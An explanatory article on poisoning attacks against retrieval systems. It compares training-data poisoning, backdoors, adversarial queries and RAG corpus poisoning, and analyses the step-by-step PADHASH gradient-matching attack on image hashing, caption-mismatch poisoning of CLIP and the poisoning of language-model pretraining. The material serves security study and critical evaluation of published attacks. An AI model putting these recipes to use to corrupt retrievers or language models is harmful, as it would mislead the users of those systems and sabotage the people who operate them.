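# Poisoning attacks on retrieval systems, compared with adversarial queries and backdoors

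## How does a retrieval system work, and where can it be attacked?

A retrieval system searches a store of items, such as images, passages of text or pieces of code, and returns those most similar to a query. Reverse image search works this way, as does retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using retrieved documents. Older text search ranks documents by the keywords they share with the query. Many newer systems instead use a trained neural network, called the *retrieval model* or *retriever*, to turn the query and each stored item into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. The system then ranks items by how close their embeddings are to the query's.

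A retrieval model learns from examples which things to treat as alike, so an attacker who can add examples to the training data can change what it learns. This is poisoning in the strict sense. Researchers also study attackers who alter the query, hide a trigger in the model, or plant documents in the collection being searched, and many papers call planting documents "poisoning" too. These attacks differ in which part of the system the attacker targets and when.

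### From training to a ranked list

The operator of a retrieval system first trains the model on a *training set*, from which it learns what counts as similar. The model then encodes the *collection*, the items that users will search, and the operator stores the embeddings in an index. When a query arrives, the model encodes it too, and the system returns the k items with the nearest embeddings. A search over millions of items can be fast because only the query has to pass through the neural network at search time.

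The training set and the collection may be separate or overlap. *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of poisoned image search, assumes that the owner retrains the model once many new images have entered the database, so uploaded images become training examples. Text search often adds another stage, described in the survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A fast retriever first picks a small set of candidates from the whole collection. A slower model then reads each candidate together with the query and reorders them, so it never processes a document that the retriever missed.

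### Image search with binary codes

Deep hashing trains a neural network to turn each image into a short binary code. Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *DarkHash*, give the usual formulation. The last layer of the network produces K numbers, and the sign function replaces each positive number with +1 and every other number with −1. The system then ranks stored images by *Hamming distance*, the number of positions at which two codes differ. For two K-bit codes a and b,

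d(a, b) = (K − a · b) / 2

where a · b is the dot product: multiply the codes position by position and add up. A position where the codes agree contributes +1 and a position where they differ contributes −1, so the dot product equals (K − d) − d, or K − 2d. Solving for d gives the formula.

The network learns its codes from labelled images, which are its only information about what a dog is. *DiffHash* (2025) counts two images as similar if they share at least one label. *A Survey on Deep Hashing Methods* (2020) describes a common training scheme that compares the similarity of two codes with the similarity of the two images' labels and penalises the mismatch.

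In a small example of ranking with eight-bit codes, the query is a photograph of a dog, and the collection holds two dog images and one image the user would not want to see.

| Image | Code | Dot product with the query | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: dog photograph | + + − + − − + − | 8 | 0 |
| Stored dog image A | + + − + − − + + | 6 | 1 |
| Stored dog image B | + + + + − − + − | 6 | 1 |
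| Stored unwanted image | − + + − + + + + | −4 | 6 |

The system returns the two dog images first, each one bit away from the query's code, and the unwanted image last, six bits away. If bits 1, 4 and 5 of the query's code flip, the unwanted image is three bits away and each dog image is four, so the unwanted image comes first. Each flip brings the query's code one bit closer to the unwanted image and takes it one bit further from both dog images. This narrows the gap by two bits, so three flips are enough to overcome a gap of five.

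### Text search with two encoders

The standard design for text dates from Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. They trained two copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, one to encode questions and one to encode passages. Each copy turns its input into an embedding of 768 numbers, and a passage's score for a question is the inner product of their embeddings (the same multiply-and-add as above, but with ordinary numbers instead of ±1). They cut Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words and encoded them all in advance. At four bytes a number, those embeddings take up about 65 gigabytes. Codes of 64 bits would take up about 170 megabytes, which is much of the reason hashing is attractive for very large collections.

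The encoders learn through a *contrastive loss*, a training objective that pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. Let s⁺ be the score of the passage that answers the question, and s₁, …, sₙ the scores of n passages that do not. The loss is

L = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)) ]

If the right passage scores 2 and two wrong ones score 0, the loss is 0.24. If all three score 0, it is 1.10. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce the loss, which it can do by raising s⁺ or lowering the wrong passages' scores.

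Wrong passages for training are easy to obtain. Karpukhin and colleagues processed 128 questions at a time and, for each question, used the passages belonging to the other 127 as wrong answers. They also added, for each question, a passage that matched its keywords but lacked the answer. Each training pair therefore affects what the model learns about every question in its batch. The model also doesn't need many pairs. A retriever trained on 1,000 examples beat the keyword method BM25 on the development set of Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. An attacker who controls one per cent of a training set that size has ten pairs.

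Current models use the same training loss but differ in other parts of their design. *Yalda-Embedding* (2026), a Persian retriever, uses one network for both queries and documents, so the "two encoders" can be the same network. It scores by cosine similarity, the inner product of embeddings scaled to length one. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) applies the loss to retrieving document pages as images, and its score compares many small embeddings per item.

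### Four places to attack

An attacker can act on the training set, the model file, the collection or the query.

In *training-data poisoning*, the attacker adds or alters training examples before or during training. The operator unknowingly trains on them, and the resulting model misbehaves. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists open datasets, web scraping and outside data vendors as the entry points. In the eight-bit example, the dog photograph is unchanged, but the poisoned model gives it a code with bits 1, 4 and 5 flipped. (Real retraining would also change the codes of the stored images, but the example keeps them fixed.) The poisoning is *triggerless* when it affects chosen queries that nobody has modified, as in the attack by Li and colleagues.

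A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. The dog photograph keeps its correct code unless the square is added, which gives it a code close to that of the unwanted image. Attackers can plant a backdoor through the training set, so backdoors overlap with training-data poisoning, but they can also do it by altering the model file. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack of this second kind, in which a company trains a hashing model and uploads it to a public platform. The attacker downloads the model, retrains its later layers on unrelated public images, without needing the company's training data, and uploads the altered version for victims to install.

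An *adversarial query* is one that the attacker changes slightly at search time, for instance by shifting pixel values by amounts too small to notice, until the model gives it the wrong code. The model, the stored images and their codes are unchanged, so the three flipped bits come from the altered pixels.

In *collection poisoning*, which papers usually call "corpus poisoning", the attacker plants items in the searched collection. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), the attacker can publish content that the system will index, but cannot change the query, the clean documents or the retriever's parameters. Someone attacking the eight-bit system this way would look for an unwanted image that the existing model gives the same code as the dog photograph, or a nearby one. An image with the same code is at distance zero, so it outranks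 both dogs.

If the operator later trains on the collection, a single planted item can both appear in results and corrupt the model. It can appear in results as soon as the system indexes it, and it stops appearing once the operator deletes it. It cannot affect the model until the next training run, and deleting it from the collection after that run does not repair the model.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) separates RAG poisoning from classical data poisoning because the attacker needs no access to model weights or training. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) likewise distinguishes backdoors in the embedding model from corpus poisoning. But *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses "knowledge poisoning" both for backdoors added to a retriever through fine-tuning and for attacks that only insert documents.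 This shared label can mislead anyone choosing between defences, because a defence that inspects documents may do nothing about a corrupted model.

### The NIST definitions

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the closest thing to a standard vocabulary. The table lists its terms beside the ones above.

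| Attack on retrieval | NIST term | NIST definition, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data poisoning | Data poisoning | The attacker controls part of the training data |
| Triggerless poisoning | Targeted poisoning | Poisoning that changes the prediction on a small number of chosen samples |
| Backdoor | Backdoor poisoning | Poisoning that produces behaviour of the attacker's choosing on inputs with a particular pattern |
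| Altered model file | Model poisoning | Poisoning through control of the model's parameters |
| Adversarial query | Adversarial example | A modified testing sample that causes misclassification or misbehaviour after deployment |
| Collection poisoning | Knowledge base poisoning | A form of indirect prompt injection, which works through outside material that a language model reads |

Most of this applies to retrieval, but collection poisoning fits least well. Classifying it as prompt injection suits a RAG chatbot, where a language model reads whatever the search returns. But an image search engine may have no language model, and the taxonomy's section on predictive systems does not include control over a searched collection among its six attacker capabilities. One could call a planted document an adversarial example, since the model also processes it after training, and Liu and colleagues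 use the term for altered documents. But "testing sample" would then be more ambiguous for a retriever than for a classifier, because a retriever encodes both the query and the items it searches.

The definitions also assume that a model makes a single prediction, such as a classifier's label, which an attack either changes or does not. A retriever returns a list, so each study has to decide how much of the list must be wrong for an attack to count as successful. Zhou and colleagues require all of the top k results to come from the attacker's chosen class, while *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) requires only one planted document among the top 20 results. Attack success rates based on such different criteria are not comparable.

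The term *clean-label attack* also needs adapting for retrieval. NIST defines it as an attack in which the attacker cannot control the labels of the poisoned examples. Text retrievers usually train on query-passage pairs without class labels, so the natural counterpart is a poisoned example whose pairing is still correct.

Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoors are the only attacks that require control of both training and testing data, though elsewhere they allow for backdoors made by altering parameters or source code. In attacks on retrieval systems, neither kind of control is always necessary. The attacker in *DarkHash* has no access to the original training data, and an innocent user can supply the trigger if it occurs naturally, as a grammatical mistake does.

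### What the attacker knows

How hard an attack is depends heavily on what the attacker knows. NIST defines a *white-box* attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A *black-box* attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and may only be able to send queries and see results. A *grey-box* attacker is anywhere between the two. In Li and colleagues' study, the grey-box attacker knows the structure of the hashing model but not its parameters, and the black-box attacker can only query it.

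Papers define these levels of knowledge differently. Liu and colleagues recognise just two levels and call an attack white-box if the attacker can read the model's parameters. The *DarkHash* attacker, who has downloaded the whole model, is white-box by that definition but grey-box by NIST's, because the attacker lacks the training data. Knowledge of a model is also different from power over it, since someone who can read every weight of a public model still cannot change the copy that a search company runs.

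Black-box attackers can partly compensate for not seeing inside the victim's model by training a *surrogate model* to imitate it and preparing the attack on that. Search engines are unusually helpful for this because each query returns a ranked list that reveals something about which items the model places close together. Li and colleagues' attacker collects the images that the victim system returns and trains the surrogate on them. However, larger retrievers take more computation to imitate. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* reports that training faithful surrogates for several retrievers built on large language models required a lot of computation.

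Attackers of a retrieval system may not know what users will ask or what else is in the collection, and the white-box to black-box scale mostly leaves out both unknowns. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* varies the attacker's knowledge of the query separately, from none of its words, to two or four of them, to the full query. Identifying the rarest, and so most informative, words requires statistics from the clean collection, which an outsider would not normally have. An attack that seems feasible against a known model may still depend on guessing the query.

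### Targeted attacks and attacks that only degrade results

Some attackers only want to make the search results worse. In the eight-bit example, such an attack succeeds if the dog images drop out of the results, whatever replaces them. NIST calls the training-time version *availability poisoning*, and Zhao and colleagues call it untargeted. It is relatively easy to notice because ordinary accuracy measures fall.

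A targeted attack aims for a particular outcome, but "targeted" has two meanings that need to be distinguished for retrieval. NIST uses it for adversarial examples when the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives, and for poisoning when the attacker chooses the few inputs to affect. Triggerless poisoning of a retriever is usually targeted in both senses, because the attacker chooses both the target query (the dog photograph) and the results it should return (violent images or a rival's product, in Li and colleagues' illustrations).

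Li and colleagues also require that other clean queries not bring up the malicious results, which makes the attack hard to detect from overall accuracy. The Natural Questions test set that Karpukhin and colleagues used has 3,610 questions, so an attack that ruined one of them would lower the measured accuracy by less than 0.03 percentage points. An operator's test set will probably not contain the target query at all.

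## How can poisoned training images make an ordinary query return the attacker's results?

Li and colleagues' PADHASH attack makes a search with an ordinary photograph, say of a dog, return images from a category the attacker chooses. The attacker gets a few dozen slightly altered images from the chosen category into the training set, each with its correct label. After the owner trains a hashing model on this set, the model gives the dog photograph a code close to those of images in the chosen category. The attacker never alters the photograph or adds it to the training set.

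The attack works even though the new training images contain no dogs and no false labels, because of how a neural network learns from each image.

### The steps of the attack

1. The attacker sends queries to the victim's search service and saves the images that come back. In the main experiments these amount to 10% or 20% of the victim's training set.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the saved images.
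3. Using the surrogate, the attacker calculates how its parameters would have to change for the target query to land in the unwanted category.
4. The attacker takes images that really belong to the unwanted category and adjusts their pixels until training on them would change the surrogate's parameters in nearly the same way.
5. The attacker gets these images into the victim's training set and waits for the owner to retrain.

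The attack takes little computing. On a single consumer graphics card, Li and colleagues trained a surrogate in about 80 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for the victim's model, and prepared 100 poisoned images in about a minute. Collecting the images to train the surrogate takes more effort. One of their training sets has 130,000 images, so collecting 10% of it, or 13,000 images, would take at least 325 searches at 40 results per search. The attacker also needs a category label for each saved image, which a search service may not supply.

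People then have to search with the photograph. Li and colleagues suggest that the attacker could spread it on social media and wait for others to search with it, or could run the search themselves and publicise the results to embarrass the company.

### Copying a gradient

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. For each training image, the *gradient* lists how quickly the loss would rise if each parameter increased. Training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters, which lowers the loss, then repeats with other images.

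Let x_v be the target query, y_t the label of the unwanted category, f the surrogate model, θ its parameters and L the loss used to train hashing models. The attacker first calculates

G_v = ∇_θ L(f(x_v), y_t)

This is the gradient that the dog photograph would produce if it sat in the training set with the unwanted category's label. Training on that mislabelled photograph would move its code towards the unwanted images. But PADHASH is a clean-label attack, so the attacker has to get the same effect from images whose labels are right. The attacker takes n images x₁, …, xₙ from the unwanted category, adds a small perturbation δᵢ to each, and calculates their average gradient:

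G_p = ∇_θ (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), y_t)

Suppose a model has only two parameters and G_v is (3, 4). If the poisoned images also have the gradient (3, 4), and training subtracts 0.01 times that gradient from the parameters, the loss on "this dog belongs to the unwanted category" changes by about −0.01 × (3 × 3 + 4 × 4) = −0.25, so the model becomes slightly more likely to put the dog in that category. If the poisoned images had the gradient (4, −3) instead, the sum would be 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, and training on them would barely change the loss. Real models have millions of parameters, but the calculation is the same. The attacker therefore wants perturbations that make the two gradients point in the same direction.

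*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced gradient matching to attack image classifiers, which give each image a label instead of a code. The attacker needs pixel changes that make a model trained on the altered images produce the desired mistake. Solving this nested problem directly would mean tracing the whole of training back to the pixels, which is intractable for deep networks. An earlier method, MetaPoison, approximated this by simulating a few training steps at a time. Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days of GPU time to poison ImageNet, a dataset of over a million labelled photographs. Gradient matching took less than four hours, because it compares gradients at one fixed setting of the parameters and uses only the images being poisoned.

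With that shortcut, the attacker matches the gradients at only one parameter setting, but the victim's model starts from different parameters and passes through many settings during training. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the training gradient stays aligned with G_v and the training steps are small enough, the loss on the attacker's goal keeps falling until it levels off. The proof assumes the alignment, so they also measured it. Early in training, the gradients of both a poisoned and a clean model pointed partly in the attacker's direction. Later, the clean model's gradient pointed partly in the opposite direction, while the poisoned model's alignment stayed positive until training ended.

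### Direction and size

Geiping and colleagues matched only the direction of the gradients, because their size varies greatly over the course of training. They minimised one minus the cosine of the angle between G_v and G_p, which is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Li and colleagues keep this direction term and add a second term for the difference between the gradients. They call the combination Strict Gradient-Matching and choose the perturbations that minimise

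(1 − α) · [1 − (G_v · G_p) / (‖G_v‖ ‖G_p‖)] + α · ‖G_v − G_p‖ / (‖G_v‖ ‖G_p‖)

where ‖G‖ is the length of a gradient and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the difference term. No pixel value may change by more than a limit σ. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the limit is 16 for the small images of one dataset and 8 for the larger images of another.

If G_v = (3, 4) and G_p = (6, 8), their lengths are 5 and 10 and their dot product is 50, so the cosine is 50/50 = 1 and the direction term is 0. This is a perfect match by the older method's measure, even though G_p is twice as long as G_v. The difference between them is (−3, −4), which has length 5, so the difference term is 5/50 = 0.1. With α at 0.2, the combined loss is 0.02.

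The difference term penalizes a poisoned gradient more for being too small than for being too large by the same factor. If G_p is half as long as G_v instead of twice as long, at (1.5, 2), the term is 2.5/12.5 = 0.2, double the earlier penalty. This helps the attacker, because a gradient that is too small weakens the attack more. In the two-parameter example, a poisoned gradient of (6, 8) would lower the loss on the attacker's goal by 0.5 per step, and one of (1.5, 2) by only 0.125. Poisoned images are prone to this error because they carry their correct labels, and an image that the model already handles well produces a small gradient. The new term may therefore help mainly by keeping the poisoned images influential. Li and colleagues give a more general reason, that matching direction alone ignores size, and did not test the two explanations against each other.

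The difference term also depends on the overall scale of the gradients. Doubling both gradients in the example, to (6, 8) and (12, 16), halves the term to 0.05, while the direction term stays at 0. The same α can therefore have different effects for different models and training losses, so the attacker has to find a good value by trial and error.

### Results on image search

Li and colleagues attacked two hashing methods. *Central Similarity Quantization for Efficient Image and Video Retrieval* (2019) introduced the first, CSQ, which trains image codes towards fixed codes called "hash centers". The second, the deep polarized network (DPN), uses a loss with steeper gradients. They tested mainly on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small training images in ten categories, and ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 130,000 training images. In these grey-box tests, the attacker knew that the victim's network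 was a ResNet50.

An attack counted as successful if more than 30% of the top 40 results (at least 13 images) belonged to the unwanted category. The attacker added 65 poisoned images to ImageNet100 (0.05% of the training set) and 100 to CIFAR-10 (0.25%, by the paper's count).

| Hashing method and dataset | Surrogate data, as share of training set | No attack | Direction only (Witches' Brew) | Direction and difference (PADHASH) |
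|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQ, ImageNet100 | 10% | 0.6% | 52.2% | 78.2% |
| CSQ, ImageNet100 | 20% | 0.6% | 20.0% | 66.3% |
| DPN, ImageNet100 | 10% | 1.6% | 79.5% | 82.6% |
| DPN, ImageNet100 | 20% | 1.6% | 77.5% | 89.8% |
| CSQ, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 1.9% | 32.2% | 38.6% |
| CSQ, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 1.9% | 42.4% | 61.3% |
| DPN, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 1.6% | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| DPN, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 1.6% | 77.4% | 78.4% |

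Without poisoning, the target queries almost never returned the unwanted category, so the attack clearly caused the change. Most of the effect comes from gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues had already developed. The difference term helps a great deal on CSQ, but on DPN with CIFAR-10 it adds a point or less, which is smaller than the margins of about two points that Li and colleagues report for those results.

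The poisoning rate is only 0.05%, but all 65 poisoned images belong to one category. If the 130,000 training images are spread evenly over 100 categories, each has 1,300, so the attacker has added the equivalent of 5% of the unwanted category. The proportion is larger in another test, on a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories and 100,000 training images. The poisoning rate was again 0.05%, but the 50 poisoned images equal half of an average category, which has only 100. The attack succeeded 93.6% of the time on CSQ and 62.4% on DPN. The surrogate data would contain only about 20 images from an average category, too few to supply 50 different ones to poison, and Li and colleagues don't explain where the others came from.

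When the attack works, it usually replaces nearly the whole list. Li and colleagues also tested stricter thresholds on CIFAR-10. Requiring more than 90% of the top 40 results to be unwanted lowered success from 67.6% to 53.2% on CSQ and from 81.4% to 74.2% on DPN. The attack may replace so much of the list on CSQ because CSQ gathers the codes of similar images around a shared centre, so a query whose code moves to another category's centre will have that category's images as its nearest neighbours. At the strictest threshold, the older direction-only method matched PADHASH's 74.2% on DPN.

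Ordinary retrieval quality barely changed. Li and colleagues measured it by mean average precision, a score that is higher when images of the right category come near the top of the list. On ImageNet100 it went from 78.6% to 79.1% for CSQ and from 77.8% to 77.5% for DPN, and the largest change on any dataset was 0.6 points. They suggest the perturbations caused the small rises by acting as a kind of robustness training, but changes this small could easily be chance. Because the score is an average over 1,000 or 2,000 test queries, it also might not reveal worse results for the few photographs that most resemble the target query, such as another picture of the same dog.

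The attack also works on images with several labels. Li and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100,000 training images from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 object categories. With the better of two values of α, success reached 82.7% on CSQ and 66.7% on DPN, compared with 57.3% and 56.0% for direction matching alone.

### Does matching size really help?

Geiping and colleagues had tried matching the size of the two gradients as well as their direction, by replacing the cosine with plain distance. This lowered their attack's success rate against a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 from 91% to 61%. Plain distance did better only in much narrower networks, with less than a quarter of the usual width.

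The two findings can be reconciled, since PADHASH gives most of the weight to direction and hashing models train on different losses. But the best balance varies a lot. When Li and colleagues raised α from 0 (direction alone) to 0.4, success for CSQ on ImageNet100 climbed from 24.0% to 76.0%. For DPN on CIFAR-10, it rose from 80.0% to a peak of 81.4% at α = 0.05 and then fell to 57.2%, so an attacker who chose the wrong weight would have done much worse than with direction alone.

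On CIFAR-10, the main experiments use the values of α that scored highest in this comparison. A real attacker couldn't measure success on the victim's model before choosing α, though testing on copies they built themselves might give them a reasonable guess. The gain from the extra term is therefore probably somewhat smaller in practice than the table shows, at least on CIFAR-10.

More surrogate data didn't always help the attacker. When the attacker's share of the victim's images rose from 10% to 20%, PADHASH improved in three of the four pairings in the table. But for CSQ on ImageNet100, its success fell from 78.2% to 66.3%, and that of direction matching fell from 52.2% to 20.0%. This is strange because having more images should help an attacker imitate the model, and Li and colleagues don't explain it. The printed margins for these figures are only two to four points, so something other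 than the variation they measured must be involved, perhaps the choice of target queries. They don't report how many target queries they used or what the margins stand for. The 78.2% should be read as one result from a range that includes the equally valid 66.3% for a better-informed attacker.

### When the attacker doesn't know the model

For the black-box tests, Li and colleagues built the surrogate from four networks and used it to attack six victim models. Success ranged from 16% to 88%, but the upper end is misleading because four of the six victims had the same architecture as one of the networks in the surrogate. The other two are the fairer test of an attacker who doesn't know the architecture.

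| Victim's network | Same architecture in the surrogate? | CSQ | DPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v2 | Yes | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 68.6% | 62.0% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| ResNet34 | No | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| VGG11 | No | 20.0% | 16.0% |

The attack succeeds against an unfamiliar architecture between about one time in six and one time in three. Guessing the wrong hashing method as well makes little difference. Success against the same two networks averaged 30%, and one combination did better than when the hashing method matched. Differences in code length also mattered little, and success stayed above 60% when the victim's codes were half or twice as long as the surrogate's.

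The older VGG networks resisted the attack even when one of them was in the surrogate. Li and colleagues suggest that VGG16 is harder to attack because it is deeper, but the shallower VGG11 resisted at least as well. Geiping and colleagues also found that poisoned images prepared on a ResNet-18 classifier worked 45% of the time on that architecture but only 8% of the time on VGG11. When they prepared the images on a mixture of networks that included VGG11, the success rate on VGG11 rose to 35%, so some knowledge of the victim's architecture evidently helps the attacker a lot.

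They also uploaded a poisoned copy of ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier on a customer's data without revealing the model, and repeated the training five times. The attacker's label for the target photograph, an otter, was among the model's top five predictions every time but ranked first only once. These results required a perturbation limit of 32, four times the limit PADHASH uses on ImageNet100.

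An attacker may also be unable to collect the victim's images. Li and colleagues tested this case by training a surrogate model on STL10, a separate dataset of similar images, and using it to attack a model trained on CIFAR-10. The success rate was 46.9% on CSQ and 28.7% on DPN. When the attacker had a fifth of the victim's training set, the rates were 61.3% and 78.4%, so for DPN most of the success depended on having the victim's images.

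### Easy and hard targets

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of PADHASH on a retrieval system. Zhou and colleagues later attacked deep hashing on four image datasets and five network architectures, but they used a backdoor, so their results don't establish how well PADHASH's triggerless attack works.

The nearest thing to a replication was done on classifiers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching to try to get 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes misclassified as each of the nine other categories in turn. The attacker had full knowledge of the training data and method and could poison 1% of the training set. The average success rate was 79%, about the same as PADHASH's on CSQ with ImageNet100. The attack worked in all eight trials for 59% of the pairings of photograph and category,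 but in less than 40% of trials for another 17%.

To find out which photographs were hard to poison, Xu and colleagues trained clean models from 100 random starting points and recorded how often each photograph was labeled correctly throughout training. They then attacked the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring photographs in each category, running 72,000 attacks in all. For planes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on photographs that models consistently classified correctly and 94% of the time on those they often misclassified. The model's confidence at the end of training did not show which photographs were vulnerable. When the attack tried to turn planes into birds, it succeeded 90% of the time on one group of photographs with an average final confidence above 99.9%, because models' predictions for them had fluctuated earlier in training.

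Part of this gap is not due to poisoning. A photograph that a clean model usually mislabels may receive the attacker's label by chance, and in about an eighth of the pairings the clean model already assigned that label. This objection applies less to PADHASH's results, because its target queries returned the unwanted category less than 2% of the time without an attack.

The gap in success rate between easy and hard targets also widened as the attacker poisoned less of the data. When Xu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training set, the attack worked nearly every time on both easy and hard photographs of dogs. At 0.25%, the poisoning rate that Li and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, it succeeded in 95% of attempts against easy photographs and 59% against hard ones. At 0.1%, it succeeded in 66% and 26%.

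If retrieval models behave the same way, an attacker who can target any dog photograph can pick one that is easy to poison and expect to do better than PADHASH's averages, while an attacker who needs a particular photograph may do much worse. However, a photograph's score did not consistently predict how hard it was to poison on TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories and only 500 training images in each.

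Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) had already found, in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, that the success of poisoning attacks depended heavily on the details of the test, and they proposed a standard set of conditions. Geiping and colleagues' gradient-matching attack succeeded 90% of the time against a ResNet-18 in their own tests but 45% of the time under those conditions, which halved the perturbation limit and used 100 fixed cases. It was still a real advance, since the four earlier methods in the same comparison averaged under 3%.

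*Winter Soldier* (2025) later applied gradient matching to the pre-training of language models, using text passages instead of images. The poisoned passages are designed to produce a gradient similar to that of a secret prompt and response, so the attacker does not need to include the secret prompt and response in the training data.

### What the owner has to do

PADHASH has no effect until the owner retrains the model. The owner of a growing service will probably do this eventually, but the attacker can't control when, or which images the owner selects.

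Poisoning may still work when the owner collects only some of the images the attacker has posted. Geiping and colleagues simulated this by deleting a random share of the ImageNet training data, both clean and poisoned. The attack worked in all five runs with half the data deleted and in three of five with 70% deleted.

The owner must also label the poisoned images with the unwanted category. Anyone who looked at the images would choose that label, because it is correct, but the owner must already train on that category. In the experiments it was always an ordinary category of the dataset. To make a dog photograph return violent images, the attacker would have to submit violent images to a service that accepts them, labels them as violent and keeps others like them in its collection. A company that removes violent pictures before training would also remove the poisoned ones, even if it didn't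 know about the attack. PADHASH is better suited to Li and colleagues' other example, in which a search for one product returns a rival's, because a shop has good reason to keep and label pictures of both.

Each set of poisoned images is also made for a single target query, and dividing the same number of images among several queries weakens the attack. When Geiping and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, the success rate was 90% for one target photograph, 65% for each of two and 36% for each of four. With 4% poisoned and 16 targets, it was 18% for each, or about three photographs in total. The method is suited to spoiling a few chosen searches, and an attacker targeting thousands would probably need a different one.

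It is also unclear how the attack would scale to a large search engine. Li and colleagues' largest training set has 130,000 images. On CIFAR-10, they found that success rose steeply as the poisoning rate approached 0.2% and then levelled off, but they varied the rate on a training set of fixed size, so their results don't show whether the attacker needs a certain number of images or a certain share. If 65 images are enough for a training set of any size, anyone could supply them. If the attacker needs 0.05%, a training set of 100 million images would take 50,000 poisoned ones, all from one category, to target a single photograph. Gradient matching can succeed on a training set about ten times larger than Li and colleagues' largest. When Geiping and colleagues used it against classifiers trained on the full ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images worked 80% of the time, but that meant altering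 more than 500 images.

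## Does training-data poisoning also work on search with text queries?

Training-data poisoning also works on search in which the user types a description and the system returns images. When both the query and the results are text, researchers have so far shown only parts of the attack.

PADHASH had to alter pixels because its poisoned images kept their correct labels. Attacking a model that learns from captioned images can be simpler, because the attacker can put the wrong caption on an image without changing its pixels.

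### What a wrong caption does

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and learns to give an image and its caption nearby embeddings, so a search engine can compare a typed description directly with stored photographs. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs gathered from the internet, too many to check by hand.

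Training applies the contrastive loss described earlier in both directions, matching each caption to its own image in the batch and each image to its own caption. Suppose a batch contains only two images, a photograph of sheep and one of an aeroplane, and the model scores a caption about sheep at 2 with the sheep and 0 with the aeroplane. If the caption is paired with the sheep photograph, the loss is 0.13, and raising that pair's score would reduce the loss at a rate of 0.12 per unit. If the attacker has paired the caption with the aeroplane, the loss is 2.13 and the rate is 0.88, about seven times the rate for the correct pair.

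PADHASH has the opposite difficulty, because correctly labelled images tend to produce small gradients. But a wrong caption is much easier to spot. Anyone who compared it with the image would see the mistake, so the attack depends on nobody checking the pairs.

### Three attacks on image search

Yang, He and colleagues (2022) tested training-data poisoning on search in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*. They fine-tuned a trained CLIP model for ten epochs on captioned photographs, with some mismatched photo-caption pairs added. Their attacker can add pairs but doesn't know the model's architecture and can't control training.

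The three attacks differ only in which pairs the attacker adds. Let T_A be the training captions about category A (for example, sheep) and X_B the training images of category B (for example, aeroplanes).

- Attack I pairs every chosen caption with the same image: (t, x*), with t from T_A and x* a single image from another category.
- Attack II pairs captions from one category with many images from another: (t, x), with t from T_A and x from X_B.
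- Attack III carries out Attack II for several pairs of categories at once.

Attack II is harder than Attack I because the test uses new captions and new images. The model has to learn in general to match sheep captions with aeroplane images.

The two training sets were COCO and Flickr-PASCAL, which combined about 32,000 photographs from the Flickr website with half of PASCAL, a small labelled collection. The table gives the share of queries for which an unwanted image appeared in the top ten.

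| Attack | Training set | Queries → unwanted results | Poisoned share of training set | Baseline | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Flickr-PASCAL | Sheep → one aeroplane photograph | 0.08% | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| I | COCO | Boat → one dog photograph | 0.24% | 3.6% | 78.4% |
| II | Flickr-PASCAL | Sheep → aeroplanes | 0.08% | 20.0% | 93.6% |
| II | COCO | Boat → dogs | 0.24% | 11.6% | 51.6% |
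| III | Flickr-PASCAL | Sheep → aeroplanes | 0.16% for both goals | 21.6% | 97.6% |
| III | Flickr-PASCAL | Sofa → birds | 0.16% for both goals | 20.8% | 55.2% |
| III | COCO | Boat → dogs | 0.52% for both goals | 12.0% | 60.4% |
| III | COCO | Zebra → trains | 0.52% for both goals | 3.2% | 51.6% |

The sheep-to-aeroplane version of Attack II used 125 poisoned pairs (25 images with five captions each). It barely hurt ordinary search. The share of captions whose own image ranked in the top ten fell from 97.1% to 96.8% on Flickr-PASCAL and rose from 83.6% to 86.6% on COCO.

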